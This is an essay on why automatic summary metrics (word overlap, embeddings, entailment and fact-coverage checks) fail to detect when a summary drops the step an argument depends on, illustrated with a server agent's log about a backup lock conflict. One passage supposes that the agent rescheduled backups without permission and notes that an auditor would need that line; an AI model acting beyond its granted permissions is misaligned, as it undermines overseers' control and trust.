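# Why meaning-preservation metrics miss the load-bearing step in an argument

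## What makes a step load-bearing

A meaning-preservation metric is an automatic score for how well a rewritten or shortened text keeps the content of its source. Some count the words the two texts share. Others compare numerical representations of the texts, test whether one text implies the other, or use a language model to compare them. Researchers use these metrics to grade thousands of summaries and paraphrases with little effort.

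Arguments are a hard case for meaning-preservation metrics. An argument uses some statements, called reasons or premises, to support another, called the claim or conclusion. Removing a reason may lose only a detail, or it may leave the conclusion unsupported. A step is load-bearing if removing it has the second effect, though people use the term in several senses that differ in important ways.

Many of the arguments that now get shortened come from AI systems. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer. An agent is a model that acts through software tools, such as by running commands or editing files. An agent log, also called a transcript or trajectory, is the full record of the agent's instructions, messages, tool calls and results. Traces and logs can be very long, so people and other models often read summaries of them.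 The reader may be a model judge, a language model that grades or checks text. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, used a model judge to help label 21,238 stretches of model reasoning by what the reasoning model had done with a planted error. On a sample of 500, their labels matched the consensus of two human readers 96.2% of the time on whether the error had led to a wrong answer. Agreement fell to 76.0% when the labels also had to separate errors the model openly corrected from errors it silently ignored.

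### A log of seven sentences

Suppose an agent looks after a company's servers. A job that writes to a database every night has begun to fail, and the agent's log of the investigation comes down to this:

1. The nightly job timed out at 02:10.
2. The backup held a database lock from 02:05 to 02:20.
3. The job needs that lock to write.
4. The backup moved to 02:00 on Monday.
5. The failures began on Tuesday.
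6. So the backup caused the timeout.
7. I moved the backup back.

While one process holds a database lock, any other process that needs it has to wait. A timeout happens when a process has waited too long and stops waiting.

Two summaries of the log each leave out one sentence. Summary A omits sentence 3. Its reader learns that the backup held a lock when the job failed, and that the failures began the day after a schedule change, but these are only coincidences in timing, and the job might not use that lock at all. Summary B omits sentence 4, so its reader doesn't learn what changed before Tuesday or what "back" refers to in sentence 7, but can still see that the job failed because it needed a lock that the backup held.

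### Reasons, claims and the rule between them

The usual terms for what Summary A lost come from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958). Hitchcock and Verheij (2006), in the *Introduction* to a volume of essays on Toulmin's model, present them as answers to someone who challenges a claim. The challenger first asks, "What have you got to go on?", and the answer is the data, or reasons. The challenger then asks, "How do you get there?", and the answer is the warrant, a rule that entitles people to draw conclusions of this sort from data of this sort. The challenger can also question the warrant itself, and the support offered for it is its backing. A qualifier such as "presumably" marks how much force the warrant gives the claim, and a rebuttal names circumstances in which the warrant would not apply.

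In Toulmin's own example, the claim is that Harry is a British subject, and the data is that he was born in Bermuda. The warrant is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. The British Nationality Acts are the backing, and one rebuttal is the case in which neither parent is British. In the backup log, sentence 6 is the claim and sentences 1 and 2 are the data. A sceptic can accept sentences 1 and 2 and still ask what the lock has to do with the job. Sentence 3 is the warrant that explains the connection.

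Philosophers disagree about whether a warrant is just an unstated premise. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, treat it as one (an enthymeme is an argument with an unstated part). The forecast of rain does not by itself entail that you should take an umbrella, but it does once you add "if the forecast is rain, take an umbrella". Hitchcock (2002), in *Toulmin's Warrants*, objects that a warrant is a rule of inference. The rule covers Jane and George from Bermuda as well as Harry, and several different rules could license the same step. Critics had complained that nobody can tell data from warrant in practice, so Hitchcock tried to do so for 50 arguments drawn at random from books in a university library, and had trouble with one. Sentence 3 is hard to classify, since it states a particular fact about one job but also connects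 the data to the claim. The classification makes little difference for tracking what a summary loses, because the support fails without the warrant whether we call it a premise or a rule.

Writers leave most warrants unstated. Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018) built a test around these missing warrants in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, using reader comments from New York Times debates. They start from a reason and a claim, such as that cats need their claws for defence and instinct, so declawing should be illegal. Then they look for an alternative warrant that would make the same reason support the opposite claim, such as "most house cats don't face enemies". Reversing that sentence gives a warrant for the original claim, "most house cats face enemies". In each of the 1,970 instances, the task is to pick the warrant that fits the claim. The two candidates can differ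 by a single negation even though the conclusion depends on which one is true, which is a problem for any method that judges texts by how alike they look.

Restoring a missing warrant takes more than adding a premise that makes the argument valid. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, describe the standard difficulty, which is that any argument becomes valid once you add the premise "if these reasons hold, then the conclusion holds". Summary A becomes valid if you add "if the backup held a lock when the job timed out, the backup caused the timeout", but this repair is worthless because it assumes the connection in dispute. Pastor and Oostdijk therefore use entailment only to check that nothing is missing, and require the added rule to fit a recognized pattern of reasoning, such as relying on someone in a position to know.

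The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* describes another approach, which is to read an argument charitably, often by supplying the weakest premise that connects the reasons to the conclusion. Hitchcock thinks that premise is too weak to be what the argument relies on, since a real rule must also cover similar cases. Generalizing the premise added to Summary A gives something like "whatever was holding a lock when a job failed caused the failure", and a busy server would produce counterexamples on an ordinary night. The full log and Summary B need only the rule that a job will stall if it cannot get a lock it needs, which any database engineer would accept. So a reader can fill the gap in either summary, but only in Summary B with a rule already known to be true.

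### Minimal support sets

Logic offers a sharper way to say which statements a conclusion needs. Creignou, Egly and Schmidt (2013), in *Complexity Classifications for logic-based Argumentation*, define an argument as a pair (Φ, α), where Φ is a set of premises and α a claim, under three conditions:

- Φ is consistent, so that its members can all be true together;
- Φ entails α, so that α is true in every situation in which all of Φ is true;
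- no proper subset of Φ entails α.

The last condition makes Φ a minimal support set. It contains enough to yield the conclusion and nothing to spare.

In the log, let *w* be the rule "if a job times out while another process holds a lock that the job needs in order to write, that process caused the timeout". Then {1, 2, 3, *w*} entails sentence 6, and removing any member breaks the entailment. Sentences 4 and 5 are outside the set. They explain why the trouble started when it did, which a human investigator would want to know, but the derivation doesn't need them. Even if we assume the reader already knows *w*, Summary A leaves only {1, 2, 4, 5, *w*}, which contains no support set for the conclusion, while Summary B leaves {1, 2, 3, 5, *w*}, which does contain one.

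The rule *w* is too strict to be true, because the disk might also have filled up at 02:10. The diagnosis is an abduction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) describes as an inference from some facts to whatever best explains them. Extra premises can spoil an abductive conclusion, though they can never spoil a valid deductive one. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who infers from a wet lawn that it rained. Learning that the sprinkler ran overnight blocks this inference, even though the lawn is still wet. Philosophers call such a fact an undercutter, and a summary that omits one can make a weak argument look strong. The minimal support set is therefore a simplified model of the backup diagnosis. It shows what the conclusion depends on if we accept the rule, but not how far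 to trust the rule.

Whether a step is load-bearing is also hard to compute in general. Creignou and colleagues note that in full propositional logic, deciding whether a given statement belongs to any support for a claim is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe to be harder than NP. The search is manageable for seven sentences but can become impractically large for a long log, which somebody must first translate into formulas.

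### Conclusions with support to spare

A text may contain more than one minimal support set. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of puzzles with several valid proofs each, gives an example in which Emma can enter a locked vault with a PIN (premises 1, 4 and 6), with a fingerprint (2, 5 and 6) or with a security escort (3 and 7). She can still get in if any one of the seven premises is deleted. The conclusion is overdetermined, meaning that several sets of steps each suffice for it and no single step is necessary.

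A premise is necessary for a deductive conclusion exactly when it belongs to every minimal support set in the text. If it belongs to none, it is irrelevant to the conclusion. Each of Emma's premises belongs to some of these sets but not all, so the conclusion still follows if any one premise is deleted. It no longer follows if premises 3 and 6 are deleted together, because every set contains at least one of them.

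One more sentence does the same to the backup log:

8. The next run succeeded.

The log now supports a second case against the backup. The failures began after the backup moved (4 and 5) and stopped after it moved back (7 and 8). Let *v* be the rule that if a failure appears with a change and disappears when the change is reversed, the thing changed caused the failure. Then {4, 5, 7, 8, *v*} supports sentence 6 without any mention of what the job needs. One good night could be luck, so *v*, like *w*, is not a strict law, but an engineer would still accept the argument. Argumentation theorists would call the sentences within each case linked, because they support the conclusion only in combination, and the two cases convergent, because each supports it independently.

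Adding sentence 8 to Summary A changes the verdict on it. The summary still lacks the mechanism, but it now contains a complete argument from the change and its reversal. Sentence 3 was necessary in the seven-sentence log but is not in the eight-sentence one, though its wording is the same. Whether a step is load-bearing therefore depends on what else is in the text. A test that deletes one sentence at a time and checks whether the conclusion still follows would find that no sentence in the longer log is necessary, even though deleting 3 and 8 together would leave the conclusion without either argument.

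### Three senses of "load-bearing"

So far the standard has been logical. A step is *logically necessary* if the conclusion no longer follows once the step is removed. In everyday arguments like the diagnosis, the reasons rarely entail the conclusion strictly, so "follows" means that the remaining reasons still support it well.

Researchers who study reasoning traces usually call a step load-bearing if it is *causally important*, meaning that it changes how likely the model is to reach its answer. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) expresses this as a probability, comparing the original chain with one that replaces the step with a corrupted version. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) instead alter the model's internal activations at the step. They count 76.9% of stated steps as load-bearing for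 one small model on artificial lookup puzzles.

An auditor reading an agent log also cares about *verdict-relevant* steps, which are those that would change the auditor's conclusion about whether the diagnosis was right or whether the agent did anything it should not have done.

A step can easily be logically necessary without affecting what the model writes next. A model that has met many lock conflicts in its training data might write sentence 6 from sentences 1 and 2 alone. Sentence 3 would then be necessary to the argument but have no effect on the model's writing of sentence 6. Something similar happens with school arithmetic, where a model can reach the right answer without relying on a step that the written solution needs. When Jia and Mu altered a number or an operation in a written solution and made the model continue from there, it still reached the right answer 94.5% of the time,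 without mentioning the change.

A small hint can produce the reverse case. For example, the agent's instructions might include a colleague's remark that "it's usually the backup". The remark is poor evidence about Tuesday's failure, and the argument from the lock holds without it, but it could still be what leads the model to blame the backup rather than the network.

Sentence 7 does not by itself support the diagnosis, and it cannot have influenced the conclusion in sentence 6, because the agent wrote it afterward. But if the agent had no permission to reschedule backups, sentence 7 is the most important line in the log. Sentence 8 also came too late to influence the agent, but it may be what persuades an auditor that the agent was right.

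Which summary is worse depends on what the reader wants to know. Summary A is worse for someone checking whether the diagnosis follows from the seven-sentence log. An auditor who wants to know whether the agent undid a recent change or made a new one would be worse served by Summary B, which omits sentence 4.

In the logical sense, the difference between Summary A and Summary B is plain. Each keeps six of the seven sentences, including the conclusion word for word, and the omitted sentences are nearly equal in length. Counting shared reasons does not separate them. In *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis*, Heldring and Torres (2026) object that standard similarity measures often confuse similarity of argument with similarity of other linguistic features. They propose comparing premises directly, by dividing the number two arguments share by the number that appear in either. For the five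 reasons stated in the log, that ratio is 4/5 for both summaries. Their full method would separate the two, but only because it requires an argument's premises to entail its conclusion before scoring begins. Most metrics in use have no such requirement. They take a source and a summary and return a number, which leaves open whether they can distinguish A from B.

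## Word-overlap and embedding scores

ROUGE, a common word-overlap score for summaries, gives Summary A and Summary B exactly the same number. Chin-Yew Lin introduced it in 2004 to compare a machine's summary with a reference, usually a summary by a person. It counts n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. If an n-gram *g* occurs r(g) times in the reference and s(g) times in the summary, then

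ROUGE-n recall = Σ min(r(g), s(g)) / Σ r(g)

where both sums run over the n-grams in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference that turns up again in the summary, and the minimum stops one word in the summary from matching several in the reference. Precision divides the same number of matches by the number of n-grams in the summary. F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R). A variant called ROUGE-L counts the words in the longest sequence that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

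The full backup log serves as the reference. It has 47 words, counting a time such as 02:10 as one word, and sentences 3 and 4 have seven words each. Either summary therefore keeps 40 of the 47 words and 39 of the 46 pairs of neighbouring words.

Another version leaves nothing out, but it swaps "backup" and "job" in sentences 2 and 3. In this version the job held the lock and the backup needed it, so the evidence no longer supports blaming the backup.

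| Version of the log | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-2 recall | ROUGE-L recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A (omits sentence 3) | 0.851 | 0.848 | 0.851 |
| Summary B (omits sentence 4) | 0.851 | 0.848 | 0.851 |
| "Backup" and "job" exchanged in sentences 2 and 3 | 1.000 | 0.957 | 0.957 |

All three scores are highest for the version with the mechanism backwards. ROUGE-1 gives it a perfect score because it counts single words and ignores their order. *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization* (2026) shuffled the words of machine-written summaries and counted how often the original scored higher than the shuffled copy. With ROUGE-1, the two always tied. ROUGE-2 did best on that test because shuffling breaks up pairs of adjacent words, but swapping two nouns breaks up very few.

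### From shared words to similar vectors

Word overlap also treats harmless rewording as a loss. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, give the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU, the standard overlap score for translation, rates "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". Their remedy was to compare embeddings instead of words. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, or one word of it, so that items used in similar contexts lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

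cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

It is 1 when the two lists, taken as vectors, point in the same direction, and 0 when they are at right angles.

BERTScore applies this to tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model first computes an embedding for every token, and this embedding depends on the rest of the text, so "lock" near "database" differs from "lock" near "door". The score then matches each token of the reference with its most similar token in the candidate text and averages the similarities. With every vector scaled to length 1, so that x·y is already the cosine, the formulas are

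R = (1/|x|) Σᵢ maxⱼ xᵢ·yⱼ

P = (1/|y|) Σⱼ maxᵢ xᵢ·yⱼ

where x is the reference, y the candidate, and |x| and |y| their lengths in tokens. F1 combines recall and precision as before. Several reference tokens can share the same partner, which ROUGE doesn't allow.

### What a missing sentence costs

Suppose each of the log's seven sentences has 12 tokens, 84 in all, and a summary drops one sentence. The 72 tokens that remain match themselves at 1 (in practice slightly less, because their embeddings depend partly on the missing neighbours). The 12 missing tokens still have partners, since the rest of the log is about the same job and the same backup. Let those matches average 0.6, an illustrative figure. Then

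R = (72 × 1 + 12 × 0.6) / 84 = 79.2 / 84 = 0.943.

Every token in the summary exactly matches one in the log, so precision is 1 and F1 is about 0.97. These scores are the same whichever sentence the summary omits. If it omitted one sentence from a log of 200 such sentences, recall would be 0.998.

If a deletion removes *d* of a text's *L* tokens, and the removed tokens match the remaining text with average similarity *s*, recall falls by (1 − *s*)*d*/*L*. The drop depends on the deleted step's length and its similarity to the rest of the text, but not on whether the conclusion still follows without it.

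Raw BERTScores tend to cluster near the top of the scale, so Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version. They subtract a baseline *b*, the average score of randomly paired sentences, and divide by 1 − *b*. If *b* is 0.6, the recall of 0.943 becomes 0.857. The loss is easier to see, but the new score is still only 6/7, the share of the sentences that the summary kept.

Many systems compute one embedding for each whole text instead of matching tokens. As a rough approximation, suppose a text's embedding is the average of its sentences' embeddings, which all have equal length and a cosine of 0.6 with each other. Removing one of seven sentences then leaves a cosine of 0.993 with the original, and removing one of 200 leaves 0.99999. Real models combine tokens in more complex ways, but the people who build them also worry that small changes get lost. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) uses a model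 that takes its embedding from the last token alone, because averaging over all tokens may dilute a small factual change.

Tests on longer texts support the arithmetic. *Sci2Pol* (2025), a benchmark for turning scientific papers into policy briefs, includes an example in which researchers deleted whole sections of one machine-written brief. Its BERTScore against the real brief hardly changed, whereas simple paraphrasing made ROUGE drop sharply. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) reports a broader test, in which researchers rebuilt summaries one sentence at a time. ROUGE, BLEU and several other overlap scores tended to fall as the summaries became more complete, when they should have risen, with correlations between −0.56 and −0.65. No reference-based metric reliably distinguished partial summaries from complete ones. According to the paper, the scores probably fell because length normalization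 rewards a short opening that overlaps the reference.

In a single sentence, by contrast, any deletion removes a large share of the text, and BERTScore does fall. *A Dynamic, Interpreted CheckList for Meaning-oriented NLG Metric Evaluation* (Zeidler, Opitz and Frank, 2022) compared metric scores with human ratings on sentence pairs that differ in one respect. Where the difference was an omitted adjective, adverb or phrase, BERTScore averaged 0.813, lower than the average human rating of 0.860.

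In *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) made 35 kinds of edit to translated sentences of roughly 15 to 25 words. BERTScore was higher for the unedited translation 98% of the time, compared with 67% for ROUGE-2. But these comparisons used both versions. Someone who receives only a summary with a score of 0.97 doesn't know what the score would be if the missing sentence were there.

The size of a drop in score is also a poor guide to how much the meaning has changed. Karpinska and colleagues divided each drop by the drop that an empty text would cause. On this scale, lowercasing a sentence reduced its BERTScore by 0.33, while replacing a number with a wrong one reduced it by 0.044.

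### Steps made of borrowed words

The calculation above assumed that every sentence resembles the rest of the log equally. Sentences that connect other sentences may resemble it more than most, because they have to mention the things they connect. For example, sentence 3 connects the job to the lock, and both appear elsewhere in the log.

A simplified version of BERTScore isolates the effect. It counts a match as 1 for identical words and 0 otherwise, but still lets several source words match the same summary word. Adding an irrelevant seven-word line, "Priya in Dublin was on call overnight," brings the log to 54 words. If a summary drops that line, six of the line's words have no match and recall is 48/54, or 0.889. If it instead drops sentence 3, the warrant, only "needs", "that" and "write" have no match and recall is 51/54, or 0.944, so recall falls by half as much as it does without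 the staffing detail.

Dropping sentence 4, as Summary B does, lowers the score even less than dropping sentence 3, because only "02:00" and "Monday" are left unmatched. Yet sentence 4 is not logically necessary to the diagnosis. Dropping a sentence has little effect on the score when its words appear elsewhere, whatever its role in the argument. Linking steps are vulnerable because they tend to reuse words from other sentences, but other kinds of sentences do this too, and some warrants introduce new vocabulary.

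An optional weighting in BERTScore could widen the gap. It multiplies each token's match by the token's inverse document frequency, which is the negative logarithm of the share of reference sentences that contain it. A word found in half the sentences gets a weight of 0.69, and a name found in one sentence out of a thousand gets 6.9. Common words such as "needs", "so" and "because" therefore tend to get less weight than names and dates, which are often rare.

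All of this is an inference from the formula, and the nearest measurements concern single words. One edit in *DEMETR* removes a conjunction or similar word, such as "thus", "therefore" or "since". *DEMETR* classes this as a minor error, one that leaves the sentence easy to interpret correctly. That is reasonable for a line of translated news, but in an argument "therefore" can be the only sign that the writer offers one statement as support for another.

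In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) report how much two scores fall when a word or phrase is removed from a sentence. BLEURT-20, a metric trained on human ratings, fell by 0.05 for a conjunction, 0.11 for a prepositional phrase and 0.14 for a noun. The cosine similarity of MPNet embeddings fell by 0.01, 0.06 and 0.04. Prepositional phrases are longer than conjunctions, which explains part of the difference between them. Nouns are a fairer comparison, and removing one still lowered both scores more than removing a conjunction did. Removing a linking step from an argument is a much larger change than removing a conjunction from a sentence, and these results don't measure its effect.

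### Negation and exchanged roles

A summary can also include a step but misstate it. A single "not" can reverse a warrant, as in Habernal and colleagues' task, yet many metrics' scores barely change when one is added. By 2023, metrics built on language models were well known to have this weakness. Anschütz and colleagues illustrate it with a negated sentence that still scored 0.67 on BLEURT-20.

Newer embedding models still have part of the problem. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) uses the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which people had rated almost identical in meaning. Eight of the nine models in the example placed the headline closer to its own negation than to the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both pairs the same similarity.

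The problem is less severe across a whole dataset. Where people had rated two sentences between 0.8 and 1 for similarity, the negated version of the original scored closer to it than the other sentence did in about 23% of cases. The figure was about 52% for pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8. It was 99% for pairs on different topics, but there the negated sentence at least shares a topic with the original, so a high similarity is easier to defend.

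*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) compares negation with other ways to damage a step. The program it describes turns a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes one element, and generates a new sentence from the altered graph. For example, "The snake bites the tiger" can become "The tiger bites the snake". The researchers tested 29 embedding models and counted an error when a model placed the altered sentence at least as close to the original as a paraphrase was.

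| Change to the sentence | Errors |
|---|---|
| A word replaced by its opposite | 30.96% |
| A negation added | 29.17% |
| Two participants exchanged | 20.84% |
| An element deleted | 10.33% |
| A word replaced by a more general one | 8.69% |

The reassuring figure for deleted elements doesn't cover the omission in Summary A. To ensure that each altered sentence differed in meaning, Li and colleagues kept only those that a separate model judged, with more than 90% confidence, to contradict the original. The deletions that passed this filter were unusual ones that changed what the sentence asserted. Summary A doesn't contradict the log, since everything in it is true if the log is true.

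BERTScore's errors on exchanged roles are harder to excuse, because its contextual embeddings should help detect them. Zhang and colleagues used such embeddings partly because word-overlap scores barely change when "A because B" becomes "B because A". In the ratings Zeidler and colleagues collected, pairs with exchanged roles averaged 0.600 in human ratings and 0.726 in BERTScore. Pairs that differed only in voice (active or passive) averaged 0.976 in human ratings but 0.512 in BERTScore. BERTScore therefore penalized a change in who did what to whom less than a change of grammar that preserved the meaning.

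*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) raises a serious objection to most negation tests. Adding a "not" leaves nearly all the other words in place, while a faithful restatement replaces many of them. In the paper's own material, reversals shared about 72% of their combined vocabulary with the original, and full rewrites shared about 6%. A comparison that ignores this difference therefore tests sensitivity to wording as much as sensitivity to negation. In that comparison, reversing a decision seemed to move the embedding less than restating it in all 180 cases. Once the researchers matched the edits for word overlap, the reversal moved the embedding further in 29 of 36 comparisons.

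Embeddings do register negation, then, and claims that they can't represent it go too far. But using a similarity threshold to approve summaries is still risky, because real summaries differ in how many words they share with the log. A summary that faithfully rewords the log can easily score lower than a near-copy that wrongly says the job doesn't need the lock.

### Better embeddings and the cost of omission

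These scores were designed to rank systems rather than to check individual summaries. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the outputs of 363 translation and image-captioning systems, mainly to see whether it ranked the systems as people did. For translation into English from six of seven languages, its averages correlated with human judgments at 0.98 or better. A score can rank systems correctly even if it hardly reacts to a particular missing step, as long as better systems score higher on average over many sentences. A high correlation across systems is therefore little evidence that the score can judge one summary of one agent log.

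Training can also make embeddings more sensitive to negation. Anschütz and colleagues trained MPNet on pairs of sentences and their negations, which raised the relative drop in similarity for a negated sentence from 0.14 to 0.65. The drop for a missing conjunction stayed at 0.01, so the training did not make the model more sensitive to the loss of words like "therefore".

In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) added hedged sentences to the training data, such as versions with "probably" or "it is unclear if". This matters for arguments because a dropped qualifier overstates the conclusion. Before training, MPNet gave "Global warming is real" a similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.78 with a sentence saying there was no doubt it was real. Afterwards, the scores were 0.39 and 0.85. The model's average on four negation benchmarks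 rose from 32 to 54, but its retrieval score fell from 43 to 36 and its clustering score from 44 to 37. Searching and sorting documents by topic benefits from treating a sentence and its negation as similar, so training a model to separate them can make it worse at those tasks.

Adeola made the most direct attempt to train an embedding that tracks facts instead of wording. The training data were 66,610 passages, each with two rewrites by a language model. One rewrite kept all the facts in a new style, and the other kept nearly all the wording but changed one fact or logical relation, such as by swapping cause and effect. Training rewarded the model for placing the original nearer to the faithful rewrite than to the altered one.

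Before training, the altered copy scored closer to the original than the faithful rewrite did in 99.58% of test cases. The altered copies averaged 116 words, about as long as the originals, while the faithful rewrites averaged 574, so this figure reflects length and wording as well as insensitivity to facts. Training reduced it to about 71% and shifted the gap between the two similarity scores in the faithful rewrite's favor in 98.5% of cases.

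The drawback was that training made the model's similarity scores agree less with expert ratings of summaries. Adeola applied both versions of the model to SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries with expert ratings, and correlated each summary's similarity to its article with those ratings. For consistency, which is whether the article supports the summary's claims, the correlation was only 0.206 before training and fell to 0.020 afterwards. For relevance, it fell from 0.412 to 0.120.

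This is probably because the training examples taught the model to treat any missing fact as a difference. A summary of an article about Chelsea and the footballer Yoshinori Muto had full marks for consistency, but its similarity to the article dropped from 0.91 to 0.45 because it left out details, as summaries must. Another summary made false claims about the footballers in its article, yet its similarity score rose from 0.41 to 0.89. It shared so many names with the article that the wrong relations between them had little effect on the score.

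A stronger penalty for omission would not separate Summary A from Summary B, because each omits one seven-word sentence and the penalty would lower both scores. The omitted sentences differ in what the rest of the log can support without them, and neither word counts nor distances between embeddings measure that.

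## Entailment and question-answering checks

An entailment-based consistency check tests whether the source supports each statement in a summary. Researchers developed these checks mainly to catch summaries that made things up. They are poorly suited to catching a missing reason, because they examine only the statements in the summary, and the missing reason isn't among them.

### From the summary back to the source

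SummaC, a check from 2022, splits both texts into sentences. A trained classifier estimates the probability that source sentence dⱼ entails summary sentence sᵢ. The simplest version keeps the best match for each of the summary's *n* sentences and averages the results:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ P(dⱼ entails sᵢ)

AlignScore (2023) compares each summary sentence with longer passages of the source, so that support can come from several neighbouring sentences, and averages the best matches. QAFactEval (2022) picks out phrases in the summary, generates a question that each phrase answers, has a model answer the same question from the source, and scores how well the two answers agree.

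All three should detect the error that ROUGE missed in the backup log example, where "backup" and "job" are swapped in sentences 2 and 3. The real log doesn't support those two sentences, so SummaC's formula gives about 5/7. A question such as "What held the lock from 02:05 to 02:20?" exposes the same error, because the answer is "the job" in the summary and "the backup" in the log.

The entailment score doesn't detect deletions. If a summary consists of sentences copied from the source, every sᵢ is identical to some dⱼ, and a sentence entails itself. Each maximum is then 1 (a real classifier might give 0.99), and so is the average. Summary A, which lacks the warrant, therefore scores 1, as do Summary B and the single sentence "So the backup caused the timeout", which gives no reasons. QAFactEval also misses deletions, because its questions come from the summary and none of them can concern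 a sentence the summary leaves out.

The "so" in sentence 6 makes the problem worse because the reason it refers to changes. In the log, that reason is the lock conflict, but in Summary A it is a set of coincidences in timing. A consistency check passes sentence 6 because it appears in the log, without testing whether the other sentences of Summary A support it.

These are older designs, and evaluations in 2026 tend to use smaller units. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) assessed summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other models using human raters, model judges and four claim-by-claim checkers: FActScore, SAFE, VeriScore and FaStFact. Each checker breaks a summary into single-fact claims and looks for evidence in outside sources. Human-written summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average. Using outside evidence is fairer to a writer who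 adds a true explanation that the source lacks, but the checkers still don't penalize a deleted step, because the claims they check come from the summary.

Entailment rates are still used. In *SciZoom* (2026), a benchmark for summarizing scientific papers at several levels of compression, entailment was above 89% for all five models and contradiction was at or below 0.4%. The summaries almost never introduced a conflicting claim, which is reassuring about fabrication. But summaries that dropped every reason for their conclusions could produce the same figures.

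### Does the summary entail the source?

The obvious remedy is to reverse the check and count how many of the source's sentences the summary entails, but this still requires some way to decide which omissions matter. Summary A doesn't entail sentence 3 and Summary B doesn't entail sentence 4, so both score 6/7. On a 200-sentence log, a careful extract of seven sentences might score 7/200, or 0.035. A perfect score would require a text from which the reader could recover the entire source, whereas every good summary leaves things out.

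An early approach judged omissions against a human-written reference summary. *Towards Understanding Omission in Dialogue Summarization* (Zou, Song and colleagues, 2022) defined an omission as content that the reference contains and the machine's summary lacks. By that standard, at least 70% of summaries from the pre-trained models of the time omitted something. But if the reference itself leaves out a warrant, this definition doesn't count the warrant's absence from the machine's summary as an omission. Agent logs also rarely come with reference summaries.

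A user's question can play the same role. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, break the source texts into facts, discard those that a model rates as irrelevant to the question, and compute

score = covered facts / (covered facts + missing facts)

This method has three versions. One tests pairs of statements for entailment, another compares answers to generated questions, and the third gives a language model all the texts and asks it to list what is covered and what is missing. In a manual check of 50 cases, the first version's output was fully correct 48% of the time, the second's 66% and the third's 88%. The pairwise version probably did worst because it tests statements out of context. It also takes a lot of computation, because by its formula a response with ten statements and a source with 200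 relevant facts would need 43,800 comparisons.

A deeper problem with the pairwise method is that it can't represent premises that support a conclusion only in combination. Its graph links one statement to another only if the first entails the second by itself. Sentences 1, 2 and 3 of the backup log support sentence 6 only when taken together with the rule *w* about locks, so none of them has a link to it. If the question is "Why did the nightly job fail?", sentences 3 and 4 are both relevant, so Summaries A and B tie again.

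*ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2025) comes closer to measuring arguments because it starts from passages that people have labelled by argumentative role. In court decisions, the roles are issue, reason and conclusion. One sample reason is the principle that a jurisdictional error differs from an error of law, which looks much like one of Toulmin's warrants. A model splits each labelled passage into facts, and an evaluator marks each fact as covered, missing or misrepresented in the summary. The score is the share of covered facts, averaged over all the passages.

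The labels seem to be a good guide to what lawyers keep in a summary. Labelled sentences made up 7.66% of the text of the decisions but 66.51% of their reference summaries. On 87 legal summaries, the ARC score correlated with expert ratings of coverage at 0.593, and at 0.638 with a different model as judge. Elaraby and Litman also ran SummaC, an entailment check, in reverse on the same labelled material. Even though people had already picked out the important passages, its best version reached a correlation of 0.537, no better than the 0.539 for ROUGE-1, which counts overlapping words.

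ARC would detect that Summary A omits a reason, which SummaC cannot do, but it would also detect an omitted reason in Summary B. ARC weights every labelled passage equally, so with sentences 1 to 5 labelled as reasons and sentence 6 as the conclusion, both summaries score 5/6.

### Importance ratings in MED-OMIT

A doctor may read a summary of what a patient said before making a diagnosis. Some omissions from that summary are harmless, but others could mislead the doctor. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) weights each omission by its importance to the diagnosis.

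Schumacher and colleagues' method uses GPT-4 at every stage. The model first extracts facts from the conversation and identifies those that the summary omits in whole or in part. It also writes a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of up to ten conditions the patient might have, and rates each fact's importance to that diagnosis. The penalty for omitting a fact is 1 if it is critical, 0.5 if it is important, and 0.1 otherwise. For a 49-year-old woman with fatigue and dizziness, the penalty was 1 for omitting her low hemoglobin, 0.5 for her slightly reduced heart function, and 0.1 for her trip to the mountains of Vermont. They note that the trip could become critical if the doctor suspected Lyme disease.

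A second score gives more weight to facts that have no substitute. For each possible condition, the model groups the supporting facts by the bodily mechanism they point to, and does the same separately for the facts that count against the condition. Each fact in a group of *k* gets a uniqueness score of 1/*k*, so a fact alone in its group gets 1. Pain and swelling at the same joint both indicate inflammation, so each gets 1/2, because a doctor who reads about only one of them can still suspect inflammation. The penalty for omitting a fact is the larger of its importance and its highest uniqueness score, and the summary's score is the sum of these penalties.

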